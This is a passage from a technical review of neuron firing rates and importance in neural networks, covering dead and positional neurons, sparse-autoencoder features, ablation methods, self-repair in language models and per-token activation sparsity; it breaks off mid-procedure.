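I = average over positions of [ fₚ ln(fₚ/f) + (1 − fₚ) ln((1 − fₚ)/(1 − f)) ]

Here fₚ is the neuron's firing rate at position p and f is its overall rate. They selected neurons with a value above 0.05. A neuron that is always on in the first half of a text and always off in the second half scores 0.69, the maximum. But the cut-off misses some very quiet positional neurons. For example, a neuron that fires at each of the first ten of 2,048 positions and nowhere else scores 0.03.

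In models smaller than 6.7B, the most common positional neurons switched on and off several times over the length of the text. In the second layer of the 125M model, ten of these neurons together covered all the positions, and none was redundant. Larger models did not have this type and relied more on neurons that responded to broad ranges, such as all positions after a certain point. The repeating patterns took a long time to learn. Retrained 125M models lacked them after 150,000 training batches but had them after 300,000.

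Whether a positional neuron counts as dominant can depend on the length of the test texts. A neuron that is active only at the first 1,024 positions has a firing rate of 0.5 on texts of 2,048 tokens, but on texts of 500 tokens its rate is 1 and it counts as dominant.

### Newer language models

Singh and Sajjad (2025), in *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs*, counted dead neurons in OPT-6.7B and several later models. They tested the first, middle and last layers on five datasets, including reading questions and film reviews. They counted a neuron as dead if its output was always exactly 0 in OPT, or always between −0.1 and 0.1 in the other models.

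| Model | Activation function | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B | ReLU | 23.35% | 0.24% | 0.14% |
| Phi-2 | GELU | 21.51% | 0.00% | 0.01% |
| Llama-2-7B | Swish gate | 0.05% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Mistral-7B | Swish gate | 0.02% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Qwen2.5 3B and 7B | Swish gate | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

Storing the weights with 4 or 8 bits instead of 16, which was the main subject of the study, hardly changed these figures.

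Singh and Sajjad suspect that Swish is the reason for the low numbers in Llama, Mistral and Qwen. Its slope supports this, because a Swish neuron can still learn when its pre-activation is well below zero. At −5, the slope is about −0.03 for Swish and about −0.000007 for GELU. A GELU neuron at −5 can therefore learn almost as little as a dead ReLU neuron, which may be why Phi-2 looks more like OPT.

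The threshold may also miss some inactive neurons. Swish gives outputs below −0.1 for pre-activations between about −3.5 and −0.2, and one such output is enough for a neuron to count as alive, so a neuron whose gate never opens could pass the test. The result rules out large numbers of neurons stuck near zero, but not neurons whose gates are closed on every input.

Dead neurons reappear when gated models use ReLU and training encourages sparse activity. In *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026) trained models with a ReLU gate and an L1 penalty, which adds the average magnitude of the activations to the loss. Each time a neuron fires, the penalty pushes its activation towards zero.

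In their 1.5-billion-parameter model, each layer had 5,632 neurons. Without the penalty, an average of 911 were active on each token. With the recommended penalty, the average fell to 29, and over 30% of the neurons became permanently inactive. If 30% are permanently inactive, the other 3,940 or so fire on about 0.7% of tokens on average. Such a layer has many recessive neurons and at most 32 dominant ones.

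The neurons died very early in training. Cetin and colleagues tried to revive them by shrinking the gate weights that always gave negative values and adding random noise to those weights. Average accuracy on seven tasks rose from 46.2% to 46.6%, compared with 46.4% for the model without a penalty. Differences this small could be random, so the experiment does not show that the dead neurons had made the model much less accurate.

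A large share of zeros does not show that neurons are dead, just as the pooled histogram did not distinguish network A from network B. In Nemotron-H-8B, where about 93% of activations are zero, *BitSparse* found that the average share of zeros stayed above 91.7% in each of 256 batches of text. This could happen if 93% of a layer's neurons never fired, but also if every neuron were off for 93% of tokens.

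### Neurons that race to grow

Differences between neurons can also develop because some have a better start. Pinson (2026), in *It's not a Lottery, it's a Race*, analysed networks with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons that learn to separate two classes. Training starts from small random weights and goes through three overlapping processes:

1. Alignment: each neuron's incoming weights turn towards a direction that helps to separate the classes. Neurons that start close together tend to turn towards the same direction.
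2. Unlocking: a neuron's weights grow very little while they point far from that direction, and much faster once they are close to it.
3. Racing: the neurons that arrive first grow large and reduce the loss. The gradients then shrink for every neuron in the group, and late arrivals have little left to learn from.

The growth equation shows why a small lead matters. Let a be the length of a neuron's incoming weight vector times the length of its outgoing one, and let δ be the angle between the incoming weights and the target direction. Before the loss drops,

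da/dt = λ · g · cos(δ) · a

where λ is the learning rate and g is the strength of the training signal that the group shares. The solution is exponential growth at the rate λ · g · cos(δ). If one neuron has a cosine of 0.9 and another a cosine of 0.6, the first becomes about 20 times as large as the second by the time λ · g · t reaches 10, even if they started with the same value of a.

Pinson tested the account with 250 neurons and 200 greyscale CIFAR-10 images, with aeroplanes and cats in one class and cars and birds in the other. With very small starting weights, the neurons' angles early in training predicted their final sizes well. Many neurons ended up pointing in almost the same direction, and merging them left 150 neurons and raised the loss by only 0.1%. The exponential pattern was weaker with starting weights of a more usual size, and weaker still with 2,000 images. Pinson argues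 that complex data requires more directions, which splits the neurons into more competing groups with fewer neurons in each.

The account explains why some neurons become strong, but not why they fire often. Multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by 10 makes its activations ten times larger but doesn't change which inputs give a pre-activation above zero. The firing rate changes only if the threshold for firing is above zero. For example, with standard Gaussian pre-activations and a threshold of 2, the neuron fires on 2.3% of inputs before the multiplication and 42% after it.

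Racing doesn't necessarily produce two groups of neurons either. During the exponential phase, the logarithm of a neuron's size depends smoothly on its angle, so a continuous range of angles gives a continuous range of sizes with a long upper tail. The "winners" and "losers" are then the two ends of one distribution, as are the high and low ratios behind the firing rates.

In *Understanding Artificial Neural Network's Behavior from Neuron Activation Perspective*, Zhang and Sui (2024) propose a different process in which active neurons stay active. They assume that a neuron's chance of firing on a new input is proportional to D + b, where D is the number of earlier inputs that activated it and b is a constant. With b = 1, a neuron that has fired 99 times is 100 times as likely to fire on the next input as one that has never fired.

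Zhang and Sui use this assumption to derive a power law, in which the number of neurons falls steadily as the activation count rises, plus a set of "free" neurons that have never fired. This would produce a large group at zero and a long tail, but no second peak of highly active neurons. They do not compare the distribution with measured firing rates, so it is still a hypothesis about trained networks.

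### Rare features and global properties

A neuron's firing rate may also reflect how common its feature is. A neuron that detects dogs should be silent on most photographs, while one that tracks brightness could respond to all of them.

Kadkhodaie, Mallat and Simoncelli (2025) found a division of this kind in a network they trained to remove random noise from photographs, without labels for what the photographs showed. Their paper, *Elucidating the representation of images within an unconditional diffusion model denoiser*, was later retitled *Unconditional CNN denoisers contain sparse semantic representation of images*. The network was a U-Net, which shrinks an image in stages and then enlarges it again. Its middle block has 512 channels, each a group of neurons that apply the same weights at different places in the image.

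For each of about 50,000 images, Kadkhodaie and colleagues averaged each channel's activations over the whole image. They then calculated the channel's participation ratio:

participation ratio = (average activation)² / average of the squared activations

The ratio is 0.1 for a channel that is equally strong on 10% of images and silent on the rest, and 1 for a channel that is equally strong on all images. The 512 ratios formed two groups. Channels with low ratios were specialised, and the images that activated each one most were clearly similar, showing, for example, dog faces, birds on branches or regular lattices. Channels with high ratios responded to most images and were harder to interpret. They were also stronger on average and less affected by the amount of noise, which suggests that they represent common properties such as brightness or the overall layout of a scene.

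The two peaks could appear even if there were only one kind of channel, because the participation ratio, like a firing rate, cannot go below 0 or above 1. For example, if each channel's values were Gaussian before ReLU, and the ratio of mean to standard deviation varied across channels as a single Gaussian with a standard deviation of 2, the participation ratios would still have peaks near 0 and 0.9. The images are better evidence that channels really differ in role, at least for the specialised channels that the paper shows.

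In *Diffusion 1*, Ziming Liu (2026) built a much smaller version to see whether the same division would appear. Each "image" was a line of 128 numbers with a constant level, representing lighting, and a 20% chance of a narrow bump, representing a dog. Liu trained a U-Net with eight channels per block to remove noise from 100 of these images, then compared each channel's activations with the lighting and with whether the bump was present.

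| Block | Dead | Lighting only | Bump only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 2 |

Some channels specialised in the rare feature, but the split was not clean. Over half of the 24 channels were dead, only one tracked lighting alone, and four combined lighting with the bump. Many of the dead channels may have been unnecessary because there was so little to represent. The counts come from one small model, so they show that such a division can arise but not how often.

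Biases probably help explain why neurons that respond to rare features are usually silent. Jermyn and colleagues trained their small networks to recover 512 features from 64 numbers, with each feature present in an average of one in 64 inputs. Neurons that responded to a single feature had moderately negative biases, which probably helped them ignore interference from other features. Neurons that responded to most features had positive biases. Neurons between these two groups had small weights and biases near zero, and they contributed little to the output.

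The task did not determine the size of each group. Jermyn and colleagues found that networks trained with different learning rates reached the same loss with very different numbers of single-feature neurons. Feature frequency can therefore explain why a particular neuron is quiet, but not how many quiet neurons a network will have.

### Rare and frequent features in sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoder features also differ widely in how often they fire. Some of those that fire most often track position, as OPT's positional neurons do. In GPT-2 small, *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) describes one feature that is active on about 40% of tokens and gets stronger later in the text, and another that is active on about 35% and is stronger near the beginning. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) reports features that track the distance from the start of a sentence,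 a paragraph or the whole text, and suggests that they fire often because position is always relevant to predicting the next word.

It is harder to explain why some neurons are nearly always silent. *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper* describes an autoencoder with 16,384 features, trained on the neurons of a small language model in an attempt to repeat work by the AI company Anthropic. On a log scale, the features' firing rates formed two clear groups. About 60% fired on fewer than one token in 10,000, and the rest fired more often.

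Almost all of the rare features had nearly the same input weights, and for 97.5% of them, the cosine similarity with the group's average direction was above 0.95, where 1 means an identical direction. On one input, 95% of them fired together. They therefore did not seem to be detectors for rare things. The author could not find a meaning for the shared direction, and leaving these features out reduced a measure of reconstruction quality only from 92% to 91%.

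A second autoencoder, trained from different random weights, learned almost the same direction, which suggests that the direction reflects something in the language model's activations. An autoencoder prevented from using this direction formed another group of rare features around a new one.

A commenter proposed that these features were still dying. If a feature does nothing useful, the penalty on activity favours input weights that make it fire as rarely as possible. Many useless features could then converge on the same direction, whatever it happened to represent. A feature would also die more slowly as it fired less often, because its weights change only when it fires. The author found this explanation persuasive.

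The evidence that the rare features were dying is mixed. The commenter expected them to have large negative biases, as in Anthropic's autoencoder, but did not find these in the replication. The rare features also fired more often late in training, though this trend is hard to interpret because the author had been resetting the rarest features at regular intervals. The group most likely consisted of near-duplicates with little use, but it is not certain that they were dying.

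Tracking the same features for longer, without resetting them, would be a better test. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) counts a feature as dead only if it stays inactive for 10,000 training steps, or between 10 and 50 million tokens, and then measures how many of those features fire in the next 10,000 steps. Shorter checks are unreliable because a rare but meaningful feature often looks dead in a single batch of text.

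## Whether strongly active neurons matter more when neurons are removed

A strong activation does not guarantee a large effect, because later layers receive it only through the neuron's output weights. In a language model, a neuron's effect on the running state depends on both:

size of contribution = |activation| × length of output vector

A neuron with an activation of 0.5 and an output vector of length 8 makes a contribution of size 4, while one with an activation of 5 and an output vector of length 0.2 makes a contribution of size 1. The first neuron contributes four times as much, even though its activation would appear ten times weaker on a histogram.

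Activations have no fixed scale. Multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias by 10 and dividing its output weights by 10 makes its activations ten times larger but leaves the network's output unchanged. The same rescaling works for a gated neuron when the incoming weights are those that produce its input value v. In practice, activations and contributions may still be correlated, since weight decay favours incoming and outgoing weights of similar size.

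A large contribution can also be unimportant, because it may cancel another neuron's contribution or point in a direction that later layers hardly use. Ablation can show whether the network depends on the contribution.

### What to put in place of an activation

There are four common replacements:

- Zero ablation uses 0 on every input.
- Mean ablation uses the neuron's average activation over a dataset.
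- Resampling uses its activation on a different input.
- Peak ablation uses its most common activation, the highest peak of its histogram.

Suppose a neuron outputs 0 on 60% of inputs and 5 on the other 40%. Its mean is 2, a value it never takes.

| Method | Replacement | Inputs left unchanged | Average change in activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 60% | 2 |
| Peak | 0 | 60% | 2 |
| Mean | 2 | 0% | 2.4 |
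| Resampling | 0 or 5 | 52% | 2.4 |

Mean ablation changes the activation on every input and gives later layers a value that never occurred in training. But it also gives the smallest average squared change (6, compared with 10 for zero ablation and 12 for resampling), so it is not clearly the worst choice. If the neuron were at 5 on 60% of inputs instead, peak ablation would set it to 5, while zero ablation would put it in its less common state.

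Whether strongly active neurons look important can depend on the value that replaces their activations. Suppose neurons P (always at 1) and Q (at 8 on one input in twenty, otherwise at 0) from the working definitions both have an output vector of length 1. Zero ablation changes the running state by an average of 1 for P and 0.4 for Q. Mean ablation changes it by 0 for P and an average of 0.76 for Q. P therefore seems to matter more than Q under zero ablation and less under mean ablation. Setting an always-on neuron to zero can do a lot of damage, even if the neuron carries no information about the input, because later layers have adapted to its constant output.

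Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama proposed peak ablation in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*. They assume that a neuron has a default activation when the input contains nothing relevant to it, and peak ablation fixes the neuron at that value. Fixing a neuron at any constant loses its information, but a constant far from the default also pushes the network into an unfamiliar state. Fixing it at the default should therefore do the least harm.

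The experiments tested this on attention neurons, the values that an attention head computes just before its output weights. The models were two language models (OPT 1.3B and Mistral 7B), RoBERTa Large, which fills in missing words, and ViT, an image classifier. The table shows accuracy with a random half of these neurons ablated, averaged over three random selections.

| Method | OPT | Mistral | RoBERTa | ViT |
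|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ablation | 55.1% | 60.1% | 73.0% | 80.3% |
| Peak | 44.5% | 51.3% | 52.6% | 47.7% |
| Mean | 42.4% | 49.7% | 51.1% | 48.7% |
| Zero | 41.8% | 48.0% | 48.7% | 48.7% |
| Resampling, best version | 29.9% | 27.0% | 24.8% | 39.3% |

Peak ablation did best in the three text models, but it beat mean ablation by only about 1.5 to 2 percentage points. In OPT, the results for mean ablation varied by almost that much between selections. With 90% of the neurons ablated, RoBERTa's accuracy was 11.2% under zero ablation but only 6.4% under peak ablation.

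The differences are small because most of these neurons have a single peak near zero, so the peak, the mean and zero are nearly equal. One RoBERTa neuron in the paper has two peaks, neither at zero. The methods should differ far more for such neurons, but Pochinkov and colleagues did not report separate results for them. Resampling may look worse than it usually is, because the text models' replacement activations came from random characters, random tokens or machine-generated text.

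Attention neurons have no activation function, so the ranking may not hold for other neurons. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) found in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization* that mean ablation did significantly more damage than zero ablation in image classifiers with ReLU. This may be because many ReLU neurons usually output 0, so mean ablation makes them weakly active on inputs where they would normally be inactive.

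The choice between zero and mean ablation seems to matter less for groups of neurons that researchers have already selected for a task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compared the two methods on such groups in several language models, and the resulting drops in accuracy correlated at 0.80 to 0.98.

### Selective neurons in image networks

The best-known early removal experiments were about selectivity, which is easy to confuse with strength. Morcos and colleagues measured how much a neuron prefers one class of image:

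selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the neuron's average activation for the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average for all other classes. A neuron that averages 4 for dogs and 1 for everything else has a selectivity of 0.6. A neuron that averages 0.04 and 0.01 has the same selectivity, because the index doesn't depend on scale.

The researchers set one neuron at a time to zero in three networks and measured the rise in test loss. In the two convolutional networks, they removed a whole channel at a time. In a small network for handwritten digits, the rank correlation between selectivity and the rise in loss was 0.095. In an 11-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, it was −0.428, so removing selective channels tended to raise the loss less. Most of this correlation came from the early layers, and the later ones showed no relationship. In a 50-layer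 network trained on ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs, there was also no sign that selective channels mattered more.

Morcos and Barrett (2018) concluded in *Understanding deep learning through neuron deletion*, a summary for general readers, that "cat neurons" are no more important than neurons with confusing responses. This conclusion concerns overall performance, and a cat neuron could still matter a great deal for cats. With ten equally common classes, losing 30 points of accuracy on one class lowers overall accuracy by only 3 points. *Understanding Neural Networks and Individual Neuron Importance via Information-Ordered Cumulative Ablation* (2018) points to evidence that removing one neuron can have a large effect on individual classes even when it has little effect on overall accuracy.

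*Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* shows how much the effect of removing a neuron can vary in a very small network, with only 20 neurons in its first hidden layer. Removing one neuron lowered accuracy on handwritten digits by 44.5 percentage points, while removing another lowered it by 1.4. Removing a third neuron lowered overall accuracy by 25.4 points but raised accuracy on the digit 5 by 5.7 points. The best predictor of damage was how far training had moved a neuron's incoming weights from their starting distribution.

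Removing an important neuron can also do little damage if other neurons are redundant with it. Removing many neurons at once partly avoids this problem. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reports that, in a fully trained ResNet-50, removing many channels starting with the most class-selective did less damage than removing them in random order.

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, avoided removal altogether. They argue that ablation shows only what happens to a network that learned to work with a neuron, and not whether it needed to learn that kind of neuron. They therefore added the networks' average selectivity to the training loss:

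L = cross-entropy − α · average selectivity

A positive α rewards selectivity and a negative α penalizes it. In a ResNet18 trained on small photographs, the best negative α reduced average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised accuracy from 51.6% to 53.6%. In a ResNet20 trained on CIFAR-10, reducing selectivity by a factor of 2.5 did not lower accuracy, and reducing it by a factor of about 20 lowered accuracy by around 2 points. Increasing selectivity reduced accuracy even at the smallest positive α tested, and the largest lowered the ResNet18's accuracy to about 25%.

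These results are good evidence against using selectivity as a sign of importance in image classifiers. They are less informative about activity, because a selective neuron can still be active on most images. Even when selectivity was high enough to harm accuracy, most channels were active on at least 80% of images.

### Adding activation strength

Meyes, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues (2020), in *Under the Hood of Neural Networks*, also examined activation strength. They trained the same small network design on three sets of images (handwritten digits, Japanese characters and clothing) and mapped each network's neurons in two dimensions, placing neurons with similar responses close together. They then coloured the map by activation strength, by selectivity and by the loss of accuracy after removal. The three colourings highlighted different areas. The neurons most selective for a class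 were not always the most active for it, and neither selectivity nor activation strength was enough to identify the neurons whose removal reduced accuracy the most.

Meyes and colleagues compared strength and damage mostly by eye, without reporting a correlation between them. Each strength map shows the response to one example image, while the damage maps use all test images of a class. In the convolutional layers, they removed neurons in groups of 25, so each group shares one damage score. The study supports the claim that strength is not a sufficient sign of importance, but gives little evidence of how good a sign it is.

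Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022), in *Much Easier Said Than Done*, found a clearer pattern by combining the two measures. They used four well-known image classifiers: AlexNet, VGG16, MobileNetV2 and ResNet101. For each layer and each class of image, the procedure was:

1. Calculate each neuron's average activation for the class and for other classes.
2. Take the difference between the two averages as its selectivity, and its average activation over all images as its magnitude.
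3. Divide the neurons into four equal groups by selectivity, then divide each of those into four by magnitude. This gives 16 groups of the same size.
4. Set one group at a time to zero and count how many places the correct class falls in the network's ranking of possible answers.

Removing the group of neurons with the highest selectivity and magnitude generally did the most damage, often far more than removing neighbouring groups. In one layer of AlexNet, removing it lowered the rank of the class "bookcase" by nearly 300 places out of 1,000, while "junco", a small bird, never fell by more than 60. The pattern was clearest in AlexNet and VGG16. In the other two networks, several other groups also mattered, and in MobileNetV2 groups with high magnitude were consistently important.

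Earlier studies may have found so little because they sorted neurons by selectivity alone, which mixes strongly active neurons with weakly active ones and averages out their effects. Hayne and colleagues also point out that Meyes and colleagues combined layers with very different activity levels.

However, the method favours strong neurons in two ways. Selectivity here is a neuron's average activation for the class minus its average for other images, so it depends on scale. A neuron that averages 10 and 6 scores 4, while one that averages 1 and 0 scores 1. Morcos and colleagues' index would reverse that ranking, giving them 0.25 and 1. Zero ablation also changes neurons with larger activations more. Repeating the experiment with mean ablation would show how much of the damage comes from losing information about the image.

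### Removing neurons from language models

Some recent methods for language models still treat activity as a sign of importance. *Modality-Aware Neuron Pruning for Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) removes neurons to make a model forget particular information. It scores neurons partly by how far their activations are from zero and how often they fire.

*The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) compared four ways of choosing which neurons to remove from three models with about 70 billion parameters: at random, by activation size, by gradient size (how sensitive the model's prediction error is to the neuron) and by a new method. Ranking by activation size was moderately effective but missed the most critical neurons. Removing only a few of those, all in the part of the neuron layer that writes to the running state, made the models worse by up to five or six orders of magnitude.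 The paper's explanation is that activation size measures how much computation a neuron is involved in, not how essential it is.

*Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) studied "Rosetta neurons", which are defined by having close counterparts in other models rather than by activation strength. A comparison with GPT-2 identified 2,672 of them among Pythia-160M's 36,864 neurons. Setting these 7% to zero damaged the model's predictions much more than removing the same number of other neurons from the same layers, chosen at random five times. Rosetta neurons resemble the universal neurons that Gurnee and colleagues found in similar models, which were usually off but occasionally very active. If the two groups largely overlap, many of the neurons that matter most in Pythia-160M would count as recessive by firing rate. But the overlap is uncertain because the studies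 used different matching methods.

*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) found that about 1% of a model's neurons were enough to solve 80% of addition problems when all the others were mean-ablated. These neurons had the largest effect on the answer, so the result does not show that they were also the most active.

For a typical neuron in a large model, the effect of removal may be too small to measure. *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (2026) removed neurons from a model with 250,880 of them and measured the change in prediction loss on the model's written reasoning. Removing one neuron changed the loss by a median of 0.000024, less than the roughly 0.0001 caused by a change no bigger than rounding error. Scores from two halves of the test data had a rank correlation of 0.059, so a neuron's rank in one half was almost no guide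 to its rank in the other. Any ranking of single neurons by the damage their removal causes would therefore be mostly noise, and so would its correlation with activation strength.

Removing neurons in groups of 100 had clearer effects. The loss rose in 45 of 50 cases, although the summed effects of removing each neuron separately were negative in all 50. *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* concludes that individual effects cancel out. This is hard to establish because the individual effects were below the measurement limit, and adding up 100 of them also adds up their errors.

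A few individual neurons have very large effects on specific tasks. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, asked four language models whether simple factual statements were true or false. They replaced the activations of one or two "core" neurons with the values from a matching statement with the opposite answer. This removed 52.7% to 56.6% of the difference that the statement's truth made to the model's answer. In Llama-3-8B, replacing the activation of one neuron was enough to produce an effect of this size.

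Ahmad and colleagues first noticed the core neurons because their activations differed sharply between true and false statements, not because they were strongly active. A search of the output weights for neurons that promote or suppress words such as "true" and "false" identified them again. These neurons are consistent with the tiny effects in the pruning study, because they are exceptional neurons on a task with a one-word answer, while the pruning study measured typical neurons over long passages.

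### Whether quiet components take over

When part of a language model is removed, later parts partly make up for it. This effect, called self-repair, resembles the masking in the genetic metaphor.

Researchers detect self-repair by comparing a component's direct effect with its total effect. The direct effect is how much the component's own output adds to the score of the next token. The total effect is how far that score falls when researchers remove the component and let later layers respond. If nothing compensates, the two are equal. If a component has a direct effect of 0.5 but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3.

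In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) named this self-repair after the mythical monster that grows new heads. They removed whole attention layers from Chinchilla, a 7-billion-parameter model, as it completed 1,209 factual statements. In one example, removing layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more to the answer. For layers in the middle of the network, later changes made up for about 70% of the loss on average. The model repaired itself even though it was trained without dropout, a method that randomly switches off parts of a network during training and that an earlier study had suggested as the cause of self-repair.

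McGrath and colleagues found two kinds of compensation. In the first, a later attention layer takes over some of the work. In the second, later neuron layers normally reduce the score of the leading answer and do so less once the attention layer is gone. Suppose a component adds 10 to a score:

| | Later part, before removal | Total before | Later part, after removal | Total after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
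| Taking over | 0 | 10 | 7 | 7 |
| Less erasure | −7 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Removing the component has a total effect of 3 in both cases, although its direct effect is 10. Only the first case resembles a recessive contribution, because in the second the later part was already active and has nothing of its own to add. In Chinchilla, compensation shifted with depth from later parts taking over to later parts erasing less, and by layer 23 of 32 almost all of it came from the neuron layers.

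In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) narrowed the test to single attention heads and used ordinary text. They found self-repair in several model families, but it was incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original effect, so the model did better without the head.

Part of the compensation for a removed head comes from rescaling and involves no other component. Before producing its scores, a model divides the running state by a measure of that state's size. Removing a head usually makes the running state smaller, so the division amplifies everything that is left. If the correct token has a score of 20 and the size falls by about 2%, the score rises by about 0.4. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat the figure as a rough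 guide.

They also found that a few individual neurons in the last layer did much of the compensating. In Llama-7B, the top neuron made up for at least 10% of one head's effect in over 40% of the cases tested. In Pythia-160M, most of the top neurons had been lowering the correct token's score and lowered it less after the removal, as in the erasure example. Different neurons compensated on different text. Among the tokens where one head's self-repair was greatest, no neuron was one of the ten strongest compensators on more than 16%, which is evidence against a fixed group of reserve neurons.

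Ahmad and colleagues tested whether components switch on after a removal or respond in proportion to it. Instead of removing the core neurons, they adjusted them in steps. At a dose λ of 1, a core neuron has its normal activation. At −1, it has its activation for the opposite statement, and at 0 it is halfway between the two. They then measured how much each later component supported the correct answer:

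E(λ) = own + γλ

The first term, own, is the support that does not depend on the core neurons, and γ is the strength and direction of the component's response to them. With own = 1 and γ = −3, a component's support is −2 normally, 1 at the halfway point and 4 after a full reversal. All three values lie on the same straight line, and nothing in the component switches on to produce them.

Of 81 later components, which included neurons, parts of attention heads and combinations of weights, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 were "counterweights", whose support rises as the core signal falls, and 16 passed the signal on. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 also predicted the results at ½ and −½ well, which fits a constant response better than a reserve that acts only after a failure. But Ahmad and colleagues tested only one task and chose components with output weights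 related to truth or falsity, so the ratio of 52 to 16 may not be typical.

The dose scale also shows a problem with zero ablation. If a core neuron has an activation of 6 for a true statement and 2 for its false partner, an activation of 0 corresponds to a dose of −2 for the true statement. Setting the neuron to zero therefore pushes it past the value for "false" rather than removing its signal, and this exaggerates the counterweights' response.

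A component can have a negative slope and still make a masked contribution. With own = 3 and γ = −3, its support is 0 in the intact model and 3 at the halfway point, as the genetic metaphor predicts. The four counterweights that Ahmad and colleagues describe in most detail do not fit the metaphor, because they already worked against the correct answer before anyone changed the core neurons. Others had little effect in the intact model and come closer to fitting it.

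The closest match to a masked ability is in the attention heads of GPT-2 small. Given a sentence such as "Anna and Tom went out, and Tom gave the keys to", three "name mover" heads copy the name "Anna" to the output. If researchers remove them, eight backup heads do more of the copying. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranked the model's other 141 heads first by their importance in the intact model, then by how much that importance grew without the name movers. A random backup head ranked above a random non-backup head 60% of the time in the first ranking, barely better than chance, and 94% in the second. Testing components one at a time can therefore miss an ability that becomes apparent only when other components are removed.

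Whether these heads are recessive depends on the input, as it does for the neurons in network B. Rushing and Nanda report that the backup heads copy names in ordinary text even with the name movers in place. The backup heads also start copying when they receive the input that the name movers normally get.

None of these studies sorted the compensating components by activation strength or firing rate, so they do not show that the compensation comes from quiet neurons. A direct test would remove a layer's dominant neurons and check whether the contributions of the recessive ones grow more than those of neurons with intermediate firing rates. It would have to use mean ablation or resampling, because zeroing neurons that are almost always on would disturb later layers even if those neurons carried no information.

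## How few neurons a language model needs on each token

Researchers usually measure how many neurons a language model needs by ranking the neurons separately on each token and keeping only the strongest. "Dominant" then means strongest on that token. A neuron can be dominant on one token and near zero on the next, so a model that needs few neurons on each token may still need many across a whole text.

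Suppose a layer has 1,000 neurons and a researcher keeps the strongest 50 on each of 200 tokens. If the same 50 are strongest every time, the layer uses only 50 neurons overall. If every neuron is kept equally often, the layer uses all 1,000, each on 10 tokens. Picking 50 at random for each token would also use almost all of them, since the expected number never picked is 1,000 × 0.95²⁰⁰, or about 0.04.

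If a neuron counts as firing when it is in the top 50, the first layer has 50 dominant neurons and 950 recessive ones by the working definitions. In the second layer, every neuron has a firing rate of 0.05 and is therefore recessive, even though each token has 50 strong neurons.

### How often the same neurons recur

Engineers have measured recurrence because it can help models run more efficiently. For example, neurons that fire often can stay in fast memory. *CoreMatching* (2025) explains that the PowerInfer system classifies frequently active neurons as "hot" and rarely active ones as "cold". This division is close to the one between dominant and recessive neurons. A later system, CoreInfer, instead picks a group of "core" neurons for each sentence, so the group can change between sentences.

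*ReLU Strikes Back* (2023) counted the neurons in OPT-6.7B that had not yet fired as the model read Wikipedia text. After 150 tokens, about 50% were still unused on average, more than if each token had activated a random set of neurons. If that set were 3% of the neurons, for example, only about 1% would still be unused (0.97¹⁵⁰). Dead neurons probably explain little of the difference, since Singh and Sajjad found hardly any in this model's middle and last layers. However, 150 tokens of one article tend to stay on one subject, so this is evidence that the same neurons keep firing within a text, not across all texts.

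*ReLU² Wins* (2024) reports that the top 20% of neurons in the lower layers of an OPT model with about 6 billion parameters are active more than 80% of the time. The figure comes from a cumulative curve, so it may mean that these neurons account for 80% of all activations, not that each fires on 80% of tokens. In that case, if the average neuron fires on 4% of tokens, the top fifth would fire on 16% on average and the rest on 1%. Most of the top fifth would then fall well short of the 0.9 needed to count as dominant. Models with about 1 billion parameters had no clear group of highly active neurons, possibly because they were too small.

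*Analytical FFN-to-MoE Restructuring via Activation Pattern Analysis* (2025) measured how often each neuron in Llama-2-7B, a gated model, was among the 1,000 most active on a token. Most neurons rarely were, but a subset consistently were. This resembles a division into dominant and recessive neurons, but a distribution with one peak and a long tail would fit the description as well as one with two peaks. *HiRE* (2024) also found substantial overlap between the neurons active on different tokens, and proposes computing one fixed group of neurons for every token and choosing the others token by token.

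*Not All Loops Cost the Same* (2026) studied looped transformers, which run the same layers several times on each token. It kept half of the neurons for each token, choosing them by their activations in earlier loops. In a batch of 16, the selections together covered between 99.80% and 99.95% of the neurons, whereas choosing the same half every time would have covered 50%. The model therefore has no large group of neurons that it never needs, but it could still have a group that it always needs. If every selection included the same quarter of the neurons and filled its remaining places at random, 16 selections would cover about 99.89%, which is within the measured range.

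*CASS* (2026) scored how much each neuron in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct contributed to the running state on coding, mathematics, instruction following and safety. In all four, most neurons scored near zero and a small fraction scored much higher. The high-scoring neurons were partly different for each task.

### Keeping the strongest 8%

Tigges and colleagues, who work at the interpretability company Goodfire, tested how many of the weaker activations a model can do without. In each layer of their mixture-of-experts model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the experts that the router chooses for a token have 4,096 neurons between them. Every token also goes through a "shared" expert. As inneratom-ai describes it, the procedure was:

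1. On each token, rank the 4,096 neurons in a layer's chosen experts by the strength of their activations.
2. Keep the strongest 320 (7.8%) and set the other 3,776 to zero, leaving the shared expert untouched.
3. Do this in every layer and measure how much the loss rises.

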